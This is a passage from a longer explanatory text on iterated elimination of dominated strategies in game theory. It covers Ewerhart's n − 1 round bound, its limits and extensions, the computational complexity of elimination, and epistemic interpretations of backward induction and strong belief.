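Even players with strictly opposed interests can need many rounds if the game has enough outcomes. One example is the four-outcome game with a different ending from the third move on. Player 1 can stop at the first move for 3, player 2 can stop at the second for 2, and player 1 can stop at the third for 4. If neither player stops, player 2 chooses between 1 and 5.

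| | Player 2 stops for 2 | Player 2 continues, then chooses 1 | Player 2 continues, then chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops for 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 1 continues, then stops for 4** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Player 1 always continues** | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Player 2 wants low numbers, so choosing 1 at the end is never worse for him than choosing 5, and it is better if player 1 always continues. The first round therefore deletes the right-hand column. Every other plan survives because it is the only best reply to some plan of the opponent. For example, always continuing is player 1's only best reply to an opponent who would choose 5.

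In round two, player 1 deletes her plan to always continue, since it now gives her at most 2 and she could get 3 by stopping at once. Player 2's only reason to continue and choose 1 was that she might always continue. Against her remaining plans, continuing gives her 3 or 4 and stopping gives her 3 or 2, so he deletes his plan to continue in round three. In round four, player 1 deletes her plan to wait for 4, because player 2 would certainly stop for 2. The elimination takes four rounds, one fewer than the number of outcomes, and leaves player 1 with 3.

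The same pattern works for any number of outcomes. The payoffs at successive stops move outwards from the middle, alternating between player 1's side and player 2's. With six outcomes, the payoffs are 4, 3, 5, 2 and 6, and the game ends with 1 if nobody stops. With three outcomes, this is the draw-or-pass game, in which player 1 can take the middle result or let player 2 choose between the extremes.

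Each of these games has n − 1 moves and, once equivalent plans are merged, n + 1 plans across the two players. At the start, the only plan without support is the one in which the last player to move chooses his or her worst outcome. Deleting it removes the support of one other plan, deleting that plan removes the support of the next, and so on. Each round deletes one plan, so each player has one left after (n + 1) − 2 = n − 1 rounds.

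Ewerhart used a variant of Rosenthal's centipede game to show that some games need all n − 1 rounds. The games above have the same stop-or-continue form as the centipede, but each player gains only at the other's expense. Player 1 would pass up 3 in the hope of 4, and player 2 would pass up 2 in the hope of 1.

Each extra round requires additional outcomes because a player needs the hope of something better to continue. Suppose the last choice in the four-outcome game is between 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 4. Player 1 can already get 3 by stopping at once, so she has no reason to continue, even if her opponent might let her make the last choice. Stopping weakly dominates both her other plans, and the game takes one round instead of three. When interests are strictly opposed, an opponent will continue only for an outcome that is better for him and therefore worse for her.

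### What "tight" means

Ewerhart's bound is tight. For every n from 2 upwards, at least one game with n outcomes needs exactly n − 1 rounds, so no smaller bound that depends only on n covers every game in the class. A typical game with n outcomes may need fewer rounds.

A game in which player 1 picks one of a hundred payoffs has a hundred outcomes but takes one round. Even two games with the same outcomes and the same value can take different numbers of rounds. Suppose player 1 can stop for 3 or pass, and if player 1 passes, player 2 chooses among 1, 2, 4 and 5. The first round eliminates all of player 2's plans except choosing 1, and the second eliminates player 1's plan to pass. This game has the same outcomes as the five-outcome game above and the same value of 3, but elimination takes two rounds rather than four.

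Østerdal's shorter proof, which works by deleting branches of the game tree, explains part of this variation. Suppose a player can guarantee a certain payoff at a position, but one move leads to a branch that contains nothing better and where the player can no longer guarantee as much. The player has no reason to enter that branch, so the analyst removes it along with every plan that could lead there.

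In the four-outcome game, this procedure first removes the ending with 1, because player 1 can get 4 there. Player 2's option to continue then leads only to 4, which is worse for him than stopping for 2, so the next step removes it. The last step removes player 1's option to continue. Each step removes a branch and leaves an ordinary tree, so the analyst can repeat the argument without tracking an irregular table. The branch procedure also takes at most n − 1 rounds, and since full rounds of elimination never take longer, this proves Ewerhart's bound again.

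The proof also shows that the number of rounds depends on where the value ranks among the outcomes. If the outcomes are ranked from 1, the worst for player 1, to n, the best, and the value has rank v, then v − 1 outcomes lie below the value and n − v lie above it. As long as outcomes remain on both sides, two rounds remove at least one from each side. Østerdal therefore needs this double step at most min{v − 1, n − v} times. After that, the value is the best remaining outcome for one of the players, and at most one more round solves the game.

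For small games, this gives the following limits.

| Number of outcomes | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 | v = 5 | v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | | | |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | | |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A game can need the full n − 1 rounds only if its value is in the middle of the ranking, or in one of the two middle places when n is even. A game with three or more outcomes needs only one round if its value is at either end. For example, a game with a hundred outcomes can need 99 rounds only if its value ranks 50th or 51st. If its value is player 1's second-best outcome, three rounds are enough.

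An analyst who knows only the number of outcomes can therefore put an upper bound on the number of rounds. Lowering that bound with Østerdal's count requires knowing the game's value, and finding it may be as hard as solving the game by other means.

### Why chess remains hard

The bound limits how many times an analyst must start again with a smaller table, but not the size of the table or the work each round requires.

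In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 legal replies to each, so there are 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) ways to plan Black's first move alone. A full plan also covers every later position Black might face. To show that one plan weakly dominates another, an analyst has to know how both would do against every plan White could follow.

To get through round one, a player must also know which positions are won, including those in which the win is a hundred moves away. A player who knew this could already play perfectly. A formal result in computer science also suggests that this knowledge is hard to obtain. A scientist at the Weizmann Institute proved that chess-like games are "Exptime-complete", which implies that the time needed to solve them grows exponentially with the size of the board.

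The word "solved" also has a different meaning in research on game-playing programs. The paper *solving games* calls a game ultra-weakly solved if only the value of the starting position is known, and weakly solved if a strategy that secures this value is also known. Ewerhart's theorem guarantees that two rounds would leave a single outcome in chess, but it doesn't identify that outcome or any strategy that achieves it.

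Hex, a board game that one of the two players always wins, illustrates the gap. In 1949 John Nash proved that the first player can force a win on every n × n board. Since Hex has only two outcomes, one round of elimination solves it on any of these boards by deleting every first-player plan that can lose. Yet when *solving games* appeared, researchers knew winning strategies only for boards of up to 9 × 9. On larger boards, they knew that the round would leave the first player with only winning plans, but they could not name one.

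## How far the bound extends and what a round costs, 1988 to 2025

Ewerhart's limit of n − 1 rounds applies to finite games of perfect information between two players with strictly opposed interests. Some small games exceed this limit when the players share some interests, there is a third player, or the players cannot see each other's moves. Theorists have settled only part of the question for infinite trees. The limit also doesn't measure how much work each round requires.

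### Østerdal's link between three theorems

The bound holds because some schedule of deletions solves the game within n − 1 rounds, and full rounds are never slower than any other schedule. Østerdal proved the result about full rounds for a much larger class of games, namely all finite games that meet Marx and Swinkels's condition that whenever one player is indifferent between two of her strategies, so is everyone else. These games may have any number of players and need not have perfect information.

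Østerdal's theorem concerns an analyst who deletes only some of the weakly dominated strategies in each of k rounds. With at most k further rounds, the analyst can reach the game that k full rounds produce, apart from redundant strategies. Gretlein had compared only the final results of partial and full deletion, and only for games in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Østerdal compares the two procedures after every round and under the weaker condition.

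Marx and Swinkels's theorem on the order of deletion then follows almost at once. When no weakly dominated strategy is left to delete, the game must already match the one that full rounds produce. This is true of every finished elimination, so the resulting games all match one another.

Østerdal derived Ewerhart's bound by combining this theorem with his branch-pruning procedure, which he calls the elimination of weakly subgame dominated strategies. Only the pruning argument uses the assumptions of perfect information, two players and opposed interests.

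### Shared interests and additional players

Even when the players' interests aren't opposed, the number of levels limits the number of rounds in any finite tree that meets Marx and Swinkels's condition, for the same reason as in strictly competitive games.

The limit of n − 1 rounds also holds if there are no relevant ties. The player who moves first is then never indifferent between two endings, so every ending is a separate outcome. A tree with n endings has at most n − 1 levels, not counting forced moves. For example, the six-move centipede game has seven outcomes and takes six rounds.

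The limit can fail if the same outcome occurs at more than one ending. Suppose player 1 can stop the game with payoffs (1, 2), where her payoff is listed first. If she continues, player 2 can stop with (0, 1). If he also continues, player 1 chooses between (1, 2), the same outcome as stopping at the start, and (2, 0).

| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
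| **Player 1 continues, then chooses 1, 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 continues, then chooses 2, 0** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

In round one, player 1 deletes her plan in the middle row because stopping weakly dominates it. Player 2 keeps both his plans, because continuing is better against the middle row and stopping is better against the bottom row. In round two, with the middle row gone, he deletes his plan to continue. In round three, player 1 deletes her own plan to continue. The game has three outcomes, so a limit of n − 1 rounds would have allowed only two.

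The extra round is possible because the outcome with payoffs 1 and 2 is both what player 1 can secure by stopping and what player 2 hopes for when he continues. If their interests were strictly opposed, player 2 would need a fourth outcome to hope for. Ewerhart's and Østerdal's proofs rely on opposed interests, so they don't settle whether a larger limit, still based only on the number of outcomes, covers all two-player trees that meet Marx and Swinkels's condition.

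With three players, even two outcomes can take two rounds. Suppose players 1 and 2 prefer outcome A and player 3 prefers outcome B. Player 1 decides whether player 2 or player 3 will choose the outcome. Before any deletion, she has a reason to pick player 3, since player 2 might choose B and player 3 might choose A, against their own preferences. Round one removes those two choices, and round two removes her option to pick player 3.

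This construction can continue indefinitely. In the next step, a three-player game of the same kind that ends in A replaces player 2's choice, and one that ends in B replaces player 3's, with new players in both. Player 1 now can't delete anything until two rounds have solved these games, so seven players need three rounds, and fifteen need four. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the number of outcomes can hold for every number of players.

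### Simultaneous moves and private information

If the players in Matching Pennies choose simultaneously, neither has a dominated strategy, so elimination never starts. The game is strictly competitive and has only two outcomes, so even the guarantee that elimination solves such games requires perfect information.

Some solvable simultaneous games take more than n − 1 rounds. The table below shows player 1's payoffs, which player 2 wants to keep low.

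| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Centre** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In round one, Top weakly dominates Centre, and Right weakly dominates Left. Once Centre is gone, player 2 has no reason to choose Middle and deletes it in round two. Player 1 then has no reason to choose Bottom and deletes it in round three. A fourth row and column, with a 1 below the final −1, a −1 in the new corner and zeros elsewhere, would add two rounds. Further rows and columns can extend the pattern, so a game with three outcomes can need any number of rounds.

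Private information can make the number of rounds grow even faster. In a Bayesian game, each player privately learns her "type", which determines her payoffs, and a strategy specifies an action for every type. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, constructed a game with three players and three actions each in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of types.

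The important strategies in their example differ in how likely they are to lead to one particular action, c. A player cannot delete one of these strategies while both opponents still have a strategy that makes c more likely, so the players have to delete them in order, starting with those that make c most likely. With 21 types, each player has more than a million such strategies. The result holds for strict as well as weak dominance, so it does not depend on ties.

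### Infinite trees in which every play ends

Apt and Simon (2021), in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, studied game trees that may be infinite but in which every play ends. In one of their bargaining games, player 1 first names a whole number, 2 or greater, and that number limits how many further offers she can make. There is no longest play, because she can always name a larger number.

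Backward induction can fail on these trees even when they have few levels. If player 1 can demand any real number from 0 to 100 in the ultimatum game, the analyst would have to settle infinitely many of player 2's decisions before reaching the root. If player 1 must demand strictly less than 100, there is no subgame perfect equilibrium, because she could always demand a little more. Apt and Simon prove that such an equilibrium does exist if the game has finitely many outcomes.

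Elimination has a similar problem in infinite games, where the order of deletion can change which strategies survive, even under strict dominance. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2025) discusses a simple case in which a player names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. A larger number is always available, so every strategy is strictly dominated and a full round deletes them all. But an analyst who first deletes only the numbers above ½, and then those below it, is left with ½.

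In 2023, Apt and Simon extended Ewerhart's bound to some infinite games in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*. They showed that n − 1 full rounds solve every strictly competitive game with n outcomes in which every play ends, provided the game meets a further condition. After any deletions, each weakly dominated strategy must be weakly dominated by one that is itself undominated. This condition holds if all but finitely many endings have the same outcome, as in a game with infinitely many ways to draw but finitely many ways to win or lose. Apt and Simon leave open whether the bound holds without the condition.

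A game with infinitely many outcomes may need infinitely many rounds. In Apt and Simon's infinite centipede, player 2 first names an even number, and the two then play a centipede game with that many moves. Player 1 would stop at once in each of these games, for payoffs of 1 and 0. But each game takes as many rounds as it has moves, and there is no limit on the number player 2 can name. Apt and Simon therefore let the elimination continue after infinitely many rounds, and with a suitable order of deletion it reaches the expected outcome.

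Full rounds would not work here. Once elimination has solved a short centipede, player 2 knows that choosing it will give him 0. A longer one that is still unsolved will give him at least 0 and might give him more, so a full round deletes the short one. Every length is eventually deleted this way, which leaves player 2 with no strategy.

### Limits from counting strategies

In any finite game, each round deletes at least one strategy and each player keeps at least one, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the total number of strategies minus the number of players. This limit holds regardless of the players' interests, their information or the kind of dominance.

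Two-player games have a tighter upper bound, which *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) gives for strict dominance. If one player has m strategies and the other has more, elimination takes at most 2m − 1 rounds. If both have m, it takes at most 2m − 2. These bounds hold because, after the first round, a player can delete a strategy only if the opponent deleted one in the round before. The same reasoning applies to full rounds of weak dominance. The six-move centipede has four merged plans per player and takes six rounds, the maximum for a game of that size.

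For most trees, however, such limits are nearly useless, because the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of decision points. Suppose two players alternate for ten moves, with two options at each move. Player 1 has 341 decision points and player 2 has 682, so they have 2³⁴¹ and 2⁶⁸² strategies. Merging equivalent plans reduces these numbers to 2³¹ (about two billion) and 2⁶² (about 4.6 billion billion). The lower of the two counting limits still allows more than four billion rounds. But the tree has only ten levels, so ten rounds are enough if there are no relevant ties. Two rounds are enough if the game is strictly competitive and has three outcomes.

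### Randomly generated tables

Alon, Rudov and Yariv also asked how often elimination solves a random game. In their two-player games, the players move simultaneously. For each action the opponent could take, a player's ranking of her own actions is random and independent of all the other rankings. A game counts as solvable if repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions leaves each player with one action.

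When one player has two actions and the other has n, the probability that the table is solvable is exactly 2 × (1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × (2n − 1)/2n). This comes to 75% for n = 2, 35% for n = 10 and 11% for n = 100.

The player with many actions can usually delete most of them. On average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n of them survive his first deletion, or about three out of ten and five out of a hundred. Deletion is harder for the player with two actions. She can delete one only if the other is better against every action her opponent has left, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ⁻¹ if he has k left.

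When both players have n actions, the probability that elimination solves a random table falls faster than exponentially as n grows. But about 37% of very large random tables have exactly one equilibrium without randomised strategies, so having only one is weak evidence that elimination will find it.

Larger solvable tables also take more rounds. When one player has two actions and the other has n, solvable tables take at most three rounds, and the average approaches three as n increases. For larger tables, Alon and colleagues relied on simulations of a million games of each size. Solvable 10 × 10 tables took more than seven rounds on average, out of a possible 18.

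These probabilities don't apply to tables derived from game trees. Ties in those tables prevent most strict dominance, but eliminating weakly dominated strategies solves every finite tree without relevant ties.

### The cost of a round

Backward induction takes little computation once someone has written out the tree, because the analyst considers each decision point only once. In the ten-move example, this means 1,023 comparisons between two options. The corresponding table has about 10²⁸ cells, even after the analyst merges equivalent plans.

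Computer scientists usually measure the time elimination takes relative to the size of the table. They regard a task as tractable if this time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Nobody knows a polynomial method for any NP-complete task, and most researchers expect that none exists.

By this measure, a single check for dominance is easy. To find out whether one strategy dominates another, the analyst compares their payoffs against each strategy of the opponent. Conitzer and Sandholm show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can also determine in polynomial time whether a randomised mixture of strategies dominates a given strategy.

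Repeated elimination by strict dominance is easy too, since any order of deletion leads to the same result. *A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games* (Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1988) gives a method for two-player payoff tables, with a running time that grows with the cube of the number of strategies. For each pair of a player's strategies, the method counts the opposing strategies that prevent one from dominating the other, so it need not repeat every comparison after a deletion. Conitzer and Sandholm explain that the paper uses very weak dominance, under which a strategy can be deleted even if the alternative only equals it everywhere, but that the method extends easily to other kinds of dominance.

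Knuth and colleagues also proved that the elimination problem is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Researchers believe such problems are inherently sequential, so using many processors would not help much with a long chain of deletions, because each deletion may depend on the one before.

Weak dominance is computationally harder than strict dominance if the analyst may choose the order of deletion. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel concluded in *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies* (1993) that strict dominance is a simple notion, while weak and very weak dominance are complicated ones. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether some order of weak-dominance deletions removes a given strategy is NP-complete, as is deciding whether some order leaves one strategy per player. According to *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*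 (2025), deciding whether some complete elimination leaves each player with a specified number of actions takes polynomial time for strict dominance but is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete task) for weak dominance.

The difference arises because a deletion can destroy weak dominance but not strict dominance. A strategy that is better than another in every column is still better after some columns are deleted. A weakly dominant strategy may be better in only one column, and deleting that column leaves the two strategies equal, so an early deletion can make a later one impossible.

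Conitzer and Sandholm's proof uses this effect to turn logical puzzles into games. A puzzle asks whether a list of variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that a set of clauses is satisfied. For each variable, player 1 has two strategies whose conditions for deletion are incompatible, so deleting one amounts to choosing a truth value. For each clause, player 2 has a strategy that he can delete only after a choice that satisfies the clause. The target strategy can be deleted once all the clause strategies are gone, so finding a suitable order of deletion is as hard as solving the puzzle.

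Full rounds avoid this search because the analyst has no order to choose. In *The Computational Complexity of Iterated Elimination of Dominated Strategies*, Pauly (2016) classified how hard it is to decide whether elimination can remove a given strategy from a two-player payoff table. The table below shows his results for games with at least four different payoffs.

| Kind of elimination | Any interests | Zero-sum |
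|---|---|---|
| Strict dominance | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Weak dominance in full rounds | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Weak dominance in any order | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Very weak dominance in any order | NP-complete | Polynomial |

All the polynomial entries are also P-complete. Opposed interests make it easy to decide whether a particular strategy can be eliminated. But Brandt, Brill, Fischer and colleagues showed in *On the Complexity of Iterated Weak Dominance in Constant-Sum Games* (2011) that deciding whether some order of elimination leads to a given smaller game is still NP-complete.

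Pauly concludes that it is unrealistic to assume that real agents eliminate weakly dominated strategies in complicated situations. He speculates that people may not even use strict dominance there, since the brain works slowly but in parallel and P-complete problems are sequential. His argument from NP-completeness applies to an agent who has to search for an order of deletion. An agent who deletes all dominated strategies in each round doesn't have to search for an order, but the payoff table of a sequential game is usually far too large to write down.

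An agent who only wants to know how a tree without relevant ties will end can skip the table and use backward induction, which gives the same outcome. In the ten-move example, the agent could predict the result after 1,023 comparisons without comparing any complete plans. Conversely, *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 1996) showed that for solvable games, finding the strategies that survive elimination is equivalent to finding the backward-induction outcome of some game tree.

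## What a round means as reasoning about others, 1984 to 2021

If players move simultaneously, an observer can count the rounds of elimination that a player's choice survives and infer how far she may be reasoning about the others' rationality. This inference can fail in a sequential game, because a player who sees an unexpected move has to give up some belief about her opponent, and what she does next depends on which belief she gives up.

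### Rounds and orders of belief in simultaneous games

Game theorists call a player rational if her choice is a best reply to what she believes the others will do, even if that belief is odd. Here, believing that the others are rational means being certain of it, and the same applies to beliefs about what they believe about each other's rationality, and so on. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce each described an elimination procedure that fits this idea. In every round, the analyst keeps only the strategies that are a best reply to some belief about the opponents' remaining strategies. With two players, each round deletes exactly the strictly dominated strategies, including those dominated only by a random mixture of other strategies.

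In *How Many Levels Do Players Reason?*, Brandenburger and colleagues state the standard theorem that a strategy survives m + 1 rounds if and only if it is consistent with rationality and mth-order belief in rationality. The number of rounds exceeds the order of belief by one because the first round requires only that the player herself is rational.

*Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) illustrates the theorem with an undercutting game. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. A player gets a payoff of 1 if her number is one below her opponent's, or if both name 1, and otherwise gets nothing. Naming 10 never wins, so round one deletes it. Naming 9 wins only against 10, so round two deletes 9, and after nine rounds only 1 is left.

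A player who names 7 expects her opponent to name 8. He could have a good reason to name 8, since it is the best reply to 9. He could also think that she has a good reason to name 9, since it is the best reply to 10. But nobody has a good reason to name 10. Her choice is therefore consistent with a second-order belief in rationality but not with a third-order one, and 7 survives three rounds.

An observer learns only the maximum number of rounds a player may have performed. A player who names 1 may have reasoned through all nine rounds, or she may expect her opponent to name 2 because she thinks it is his lucky number.

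This maximum also differs from the player's level in a level-k model, in which level 0 follows a simple rule and each higher level best-responds to the level below. If level 0 names 5, a level-1 player names 4. But 4 survives six rounds of elimination, so a level-1 player's choice is compatible with a fifth-order belief in rationality.

### Surprising moves

A player in a simultaneous game forms one belief about her opponent and acts on it, but in a sequential game she needs a belief for every point at which she might have to move, including those she doesn't expect play to reach.

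Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, gives an example in which player 1 can offer a bribe to player 2, a public official. If she offers nothing, both get 0. If she offers it, he can accept or report her, and reporting gives her −2 and him 0. If he accepts, she can carry out her plan, which gives each of them 1, or repent and talk to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and him −3. By backward induction, she offers the bribe because he would accept it, expecting her to carry out the plan.

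Now suppose everyone takes it for granted that player 1 expects player 2 to report her. If she is rational, she offers nothing. If she offers the bribe anyway, player 2 can no longer believe both that she is rational and that she expected him to report her. He might still believe that she is rational and conclude that she did not expect a report. He then expects her to carry out the plan, and he accepts. Or he might still believe that she expected a report and conclude that she is irrational. He may then fear that she will repent, in which case reporting her is his best reply and she would have been right to offer nothing.

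Player 2 is rational and the payoffs are the same in both cases. His reply depends on which of the two beliefs he keeps, and the game tree does not determine that.

### The dispute over backward induction

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play ends in the backward-induction outcome. A fact is common knowledge if all players know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end.

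The theorem requires what Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls substantive rationality. A substantively rational player would act rationally at all her decision points, even those she knows play will not reach. Material rationality is less demanding, since it requires her to act rationally only at the points that play reaches.

The difference matters even in very small games. Suppose player 1 can stop, which gives each player 1, or continue, which lets player 2 choose between 2 each and 0 each. Backward induction leads to 2 each. But suppose player 2 would choose 0 each, and player 1 knows this and stops. Both players are materially rational, since player 2 never gets to make that choice. Their material rationality can also be common knowledge, so only substantive rationality rules this case out.

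Aumann's critics objected to reasoning about such unreached points. In the centipede game, common knowledge of rationality is supposed to imply that player 1 stops at once, because of what the players would do if she continued. But continuing would show that rationality had not been common knowledge, so player 2 would lose his grounds for using backward induction to predict her later moves.

Binmore had questioned backward induction since 1987. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he says that rational players would not necessarily use their backward-induction strategies after someone had left the predicted path. He considers this generally accepted, but disputes Aumann's further claim that play never leaves the path.

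Philip Reny's four-move game shows why a departure from backward induction matters. Backward induction has B stop at move 2 because A would stop at move 3. But it is irrational for A to go on at move 1 in order to stop at move 3. If B still thinks she is rational after she goes on, he has to conclude that she intends never to stop, and he does better by waiting until move 4. Reny argued more generally that, in many games of perfect information, rationality cannot remain a common belief at every decision point.

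Aumann rejected the objection as unsound, and in 1998 he also gave an argument for the centipede game that avoids it. He assumed only that the players commonly know at the start that each will choose rationally at the points actually reached, given what that player knows at the time. Suppose that move 4 in the six-move version were the last decision point that play could reach under this assumption. Player 2 would then stop there, giving player 1 a payoff of 2. Player 1 would know this at move 3 and, being rational, would stop there to get 3, so play could not reach move 4. The same argument rules out every point except the first, so player 1 stops at the first move.

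This proof does not rely on what players would do at a point that play does not reach. It does not extend to all games of perfect information, and the choice between 2 each and 0 each is a counterexample.

Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, apparently contradicting Aumann. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces the conflict to different readings of the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". Aumann assumes that players would keep their original beliefs about one another at that point, while Stalnaker lets them revise those beliefs if reaching it was unexpected. Halpern built a model in which both results are true, each under its own assumptions. Binmore too came to accept, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified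 by reinterpreting "knowledge". The accounts still differ over what a player should believe after an event she had ruled out, and counting steps of reasoning in a game tree requires taking a position on that.

### Strong belief and belief in future rationality

One position is that a player should explain past moves as rational for as long as she can. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) made this precise. A player strongly believes a claim E if she is certain of it, p(E | h) = 1, at the start and at every later decision point h where the observed moves are compatible with E. Once the moves contradict E, strong belief in E no longer restricts what she thinks.

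Pearce's 1984 work included a matching elimination procedure for game trees, called extensive-form rationalizability. A strategy survives a round only if, at every decision point it can reach, it is a best reply to beliefs in which the player is certain that her opponent is using a strategy that survived the previous rounds. If no such strategy could have produced the observed moves, she falls back on the strategies that survived one round fewer, and so on.

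Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that a strategy survives m + 1 rounds of this procedure if and only if it is consistent with rationality and mth-order strong belief in rationality. Their result has the same form as the theorem for simultaneous games, but it assumes that the players rule out no belief that an opponent might hold. (Pierpaolo Battigalli's own version of the procedure, from 1997, also requires a player to keep her view of one opponent when only another has surprised her. According to Catonini, Battigalli and Siniscalchi dropped this requirement, which matters only with three or more players.)

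Battigalli was the first to show that extensive-form rationalizability and backward induction predict the same outcome in games of perfect information without relevant ties. Their predictions can still differ about what would happen after an unexpected move. In Reny's game, B waits until move 4 if B strongly believes that A is rational.

In Andrés Perea's alternative, players believe only in one another's future rationality. Whatever player 1 has done so far, player 2 assumes that she will choose rationally from now on and that she assumes the same about him. He doesn't have to explain her past moves as rational. In Reny's game, B then expects A to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. More generally, in games of perfect information without relevant ties, common belief in future rationality leads to exactly the backward-induction strategies.

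If A goes on, B may wait until move 4 because B has inferred from A's first move that she would never stop. An experimenter who sees these moves might mistake B's waiting for a failure to carry out the backward induction.

### Leaving the Battle of the Sexes

Strong belief does not settle every case either, because the beliefs that players consider possible also matter. *The implications of finite-order reasoning* (Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg, 2021) shows this with a game in which player 1 can leave at once for a payoff of 3 or enter a Battle of the Sexes, where the two players choose simultaneously and both want to coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. The table omits player 2's payoff when player 1 leaves because it makes no difference.

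| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves** | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 1 enters, then U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 enters, then D** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Under extensive-form rationalizability, round one deletes "enter, then D", which gives player 1 at most 2, less than the 3 she gets by leaving. In round two, player 2 reasons that if player 1 gives up 3 to enter, she must be planning to play U, so he plays L and R is deleted. In round three, player 1 expects L, so she enters for a payoff of 4 and leaving is deleted.

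Brandenburger and colleagues show that a player who leaves can have more than a first-order strong belief in rationality, even though leaving survives only two rounds. Suppose player 2 has a reputation for being tough, and both players take it for granted that player 1 expects him to play R. She then expects at most 2 from entering, so if she is rational she leaves.

Player 2 starts out certain that player 1 is rational and will leave. No rational player 1 who expects him to play R would enter, so if she does, his strong belief in her rationality no longer restricts what he believes she will play. He may think that she will play D, to which R is his best reply. Her expectation that he would play R is therefore consistent with his being rational and strongly believing that she is. The same reasoning applies at every higher order, so leaving is compatible with strong belief in rationality of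 every order.

This is possible because strong belief in a claim, unlike ordinary belief, doesn't always extend to what the claim implies. "Player 1 is rational and expects R" implies "player 1 is rational", yet player 2 can strongly believe the first claim without strongly believing the second. If player 1 enters, the first claim is contradicted, so player 2 may expect D. The second claim is still possible after entry, so strongly believing it would require him to expect U.

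In this game every strategy except "enter, then D" is compatible with every order of strong belief in some setting. An observer who sees player 1 leave learns only that she didn't choose "enter, then D", which would be irrational, and nothing more about how deeply she reasons. The observer can learn slightly more from both players' choices together. If player 1 enters and plays U while player 2 plays R, no single setting makes both choices compatible with every order.

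### A procedure for an observer who does not know the setting

Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, had worked out which strategies are compatible with strong belief of every order when the players may consider only some beliefs possible. Brandenburger and colleagues extended the analysis to finite orders to find out what an observer can conclude without knowing the players' history, reputations or social norms.

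Their procedure allows many sequences of deletions instead of one. In round one, the analyst selects some of the beliefs each player might hold and keeps exactly the strategies that are best replies to them. In each later round, the analyst selects beliefs under which the player also strongly believes, for each earlier round, that the opponent's strategy survived it, and again keeps all the best replies. A strategy is compatible with rationality and mth-order strong belief if it survives m + 1 rounds of at least one such sequence.

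Extensive-form rationalizability is the sequence in which the analyst allows every permitted belief in each round. With ordinary belief, this sequence would keep every strategy that any other sequence keeps, but with strong belief, keeping fewer strategies early can allow others to survive later. The opponent's moves contradict a smaller set of strategies more easily, and once they do, the player can believe something that the larger set would have excluded. In the Battle of the Sexes, deleting "enter, then U" in round one allows R to survive.

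Brandenburger and colleagues prove that their procedure is exact in games where every strategy that is a best reply to some belief is also the only best reply to some belief, apart from equivalent strategies. Games of perfect information without relevant ties meet this condition.

A sequence of deletions can pause for any number of rounds and then resume, so the analyst cannot stop checking at the first round without a deletion. But the set of strategies that survive in at least one sequence stops changing after a fixed number of rounds, the same limit as for strict dominance in two-player tables. The analyst cannot tell from observed play whether someone who reasons beyond that number of rounds has a limit.

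### The three-round Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose two players repeat the game three times and see each result. Extensive-form rationalizability first deletes cooperation in the third repetition, then in the second, then in the first. So a player who cooperates in the second repetition cannot both be rational and strongly believe that her opponent is rational.

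Brandenburger and colleagues find that player 1 can rationally cooperate in the second of three repetitions. Suppose the players consider only beliefs under which a rational player always defects. Player 1 defects in the first repetition, but player 2 unexpectedly cooperates. She can then regard him as irrational and believe that he will cooperate in the second repetition, and in the third only if she cooperates in the second. Cooperating in the second repetition and defecting in the third earns her 2 + 3 = 5, while defecting in both earns her 3 + 1 = 4. Her cooperation is therefore a best reply, and it is compatible with strong belief in rationality of every order.

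For each kind of play, the table compares the maximum order of strong belief that extensive-form rationalizability assigns to it with the maximum across all settings. The table uses the payoffs above and counts the player as defecting wherever the description does not mention cooperation.

| What the player does | Maximum by extensive-form rationalizability | Maximum across all settings |
|---|---|---|
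| Cooperates in the third repetition | Not rational | Not rational |
| Cooperates in the first and second | Rational only | First order |
| Cooperates in the first only | First order | First order |
| Cooperates in the second, after both defected | Rational only | Second order |
| Cooperates in the second, after she defected and he cooperated | Rational only | Every order |
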